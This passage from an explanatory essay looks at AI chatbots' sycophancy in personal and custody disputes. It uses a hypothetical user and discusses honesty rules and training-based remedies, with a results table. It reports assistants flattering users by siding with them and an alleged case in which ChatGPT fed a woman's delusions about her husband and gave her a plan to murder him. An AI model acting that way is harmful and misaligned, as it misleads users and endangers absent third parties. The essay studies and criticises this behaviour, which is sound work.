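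A polished "assessment" would do Ana little good, since a judge would probably exclude or ignore it, and it could make the judge wonder what else in her papers a chatbot wrote. It could also harm Ben before the hearing, because Ana might show it to the children's school or to his mother, and no rules of evidence would keep them from relying on it.

OpenAI's honesty rule should cover Ana's request more firmly. By default, its models shouldn't mislead users or third parties, such as a judge. But a user's explicit instruction can override that default, so her request might count as permission. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies, which leaves the responsibility with her. Users shouldn't be able to override the default for documents addressed to a court, though they could still ask for a chatbot's testimony in fiction.

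If the assistant refuses to confirm her view, Ana might fairly reply, "But you told me it was coercive control," as Line C shows. The assistant should admit it: "I did write that, and it went further than what you'd told me." This may feel to her like a betrayal, but it differs from the reversals that Li and colleagues criticise because it moves away from what the user wants to hear. The assistant should also tell her what still stands, such as that her worry about the drink was reasonable. If it dropped the accusation without comment, Line C would remain its latest assessment of Ben in the log.

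### Remedies that researchers have tried

The easiest remedy is for a company to instruct the model to consider the other side, or to rewrite the user's story from the other person's point of view before it answers. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found such instructions only partly effective.

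They also describe a study of warning labels, in which telling people that a chatbot was sycophantic changed what they thought of it but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace. So "I've only heard your side" is true and worth saying before Ana relies on an answer, but it won't undo the effect of a page of agreement above it.

Another simple option is to restate the quarrel in the third person. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) explains that the first person suggests subjective and emotional experience, while the third person creates distance. The paper's example is an opinion attributed to a professor of computer science, which is very different from a custody dispute. Ana could describe "a mother" and "a father" without saying which she is. The model would then have less reason to side with her, although it would still have only her account of the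 facts.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who respond to sycophancy by asking again to check an answer, requesting alternatives, changing the chatbot's instructions or using it less. These habits are self-reported, and the reports don't show how well they work.

Hatgis-Kessell's team trained the model itself, without needing human labels. They gave it descriptions of conflicts and had a frozen copy of it list the people each conflict affected. The model then wrote several replies, some from those people's points of view. The copy played each affected person, and the user too, and accepted or vetoed each reply in that role. Training then made the model more likely to write replies that everyone accepted and less likely to write those that someone vetoed.

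The team tried this on four fairly small models that anyone can download, and reported these results:

| Test | Before training | After training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's and humans' endorsement rates on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Endorsing a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clearing a poster whom Reddit users blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
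| Clearing both people when each tells the story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

These large improvements show that companies can reduce how much their models agree with users. But the trained models still cleared about a third of the posters whom Reddit users had blamed. The team trained a separate model for each kind of test, so the method may do worse on Ana's four-month conversation than the scores suggest. The scores also measure only the models' replies, so they can't show whether users became more willing to apologise.

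As a side effect of the training, some models began to answer as though they were one of the people in the conflict, and described how hurt they felt. If Ana had asked for advice, for example, the model might have replied as Ben. An extra round of training fixed this.

The imaginary Ben is a more serious problem, because the model bases him on what Ana has typed and then lets him veto replies. If he is a tired father who got stuck in traffic, his veto makes the reply fairer, but if he is violent, he might veto any reply that supports her plan to leave. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend the vetoes to prevent harm to the people affected, but losing control over a partner isn't a harm that an assistant should prevent. A company that used this method would need to test it on accounts of abuse separately from everyday quarrels.

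### When doubt does harm

That danger is part of a wider objection to everything above. Many abuse victims have spent years hearing that they imagined or provoked the abuse. If a woman finally describes what happened and the assistant replies that it has heard only one side, it may sound just like her husband, and she may not tell anyone else.

The objection is right about much of what an assistant says, particularly when it asks for the other person's account. An assistant can usefully ask "What would Ben say about that?" after a row over Saturday's pick-up, but it would be a terrible question to ask a user who has just written "he was blocking the kitchen door and wouldn't let me out".

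But believing the user without question can be dangerous too. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then gave her a plan to murder him. This is an allegation about an extreme case, and we can't infer from it how often people falsely accuse their partners. It does show what could happen to the absent person if an assistant treated every accusation as fact.

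The assistant can avoid both dangers because helping someone stay safe requires much less certainty than declaring another person guilty. Suppose failing to warn a woman in danger is 20 times as bad as giving a helpline number to a woman who is safe. The warning is then worth giving whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A civil court needs a probability above 50% to find against someone, and it hears both sides first. So the assistant can act on Ana's account at once without claiming to know it is true.

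It can also be direct about what she describes. If Ana writes that Ben blocked the door and that she threw a plate, and asks whether she was in the wrong, a good reply might be:

> That sounds frightening. Stopping someone from leaving a room is abusive and can be dangerous. Are you safe now, and can he see this phone? Throwing the plate could have hurt someone, and we can talk about that later. A domestic violence advocate can help you plan what to do if he blocks the door again.

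This reply takes her fear seriously and names the behaviour without calling Ben an abuser or guessing at what he was thinking. It also avoids pretending that the plate was harmless, which would break OpenAI's ban on white lies.

OpenAI's October 2025 guidance update tells models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas, but it needs to be applied with care here because its examples concern users with delusions or mania. A frightened woman's account isn't a symptom, and treating it as one would repeat the insult. The same document's mental health advice is more useful to her because it warns against being dismissive or pretending to know what the user is going through.

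The assistant should mention that it has heard only one side when Ana wants to use its words against Ben, in a statement for the judge, a message to his employer or a decision to stop his visits. She doesn't need to hear it while she is describing the kitchen door. With the same approach, a dishonest user would get some sympathy and a helpline number, but nothing like the reports that Jane Doe's family received.
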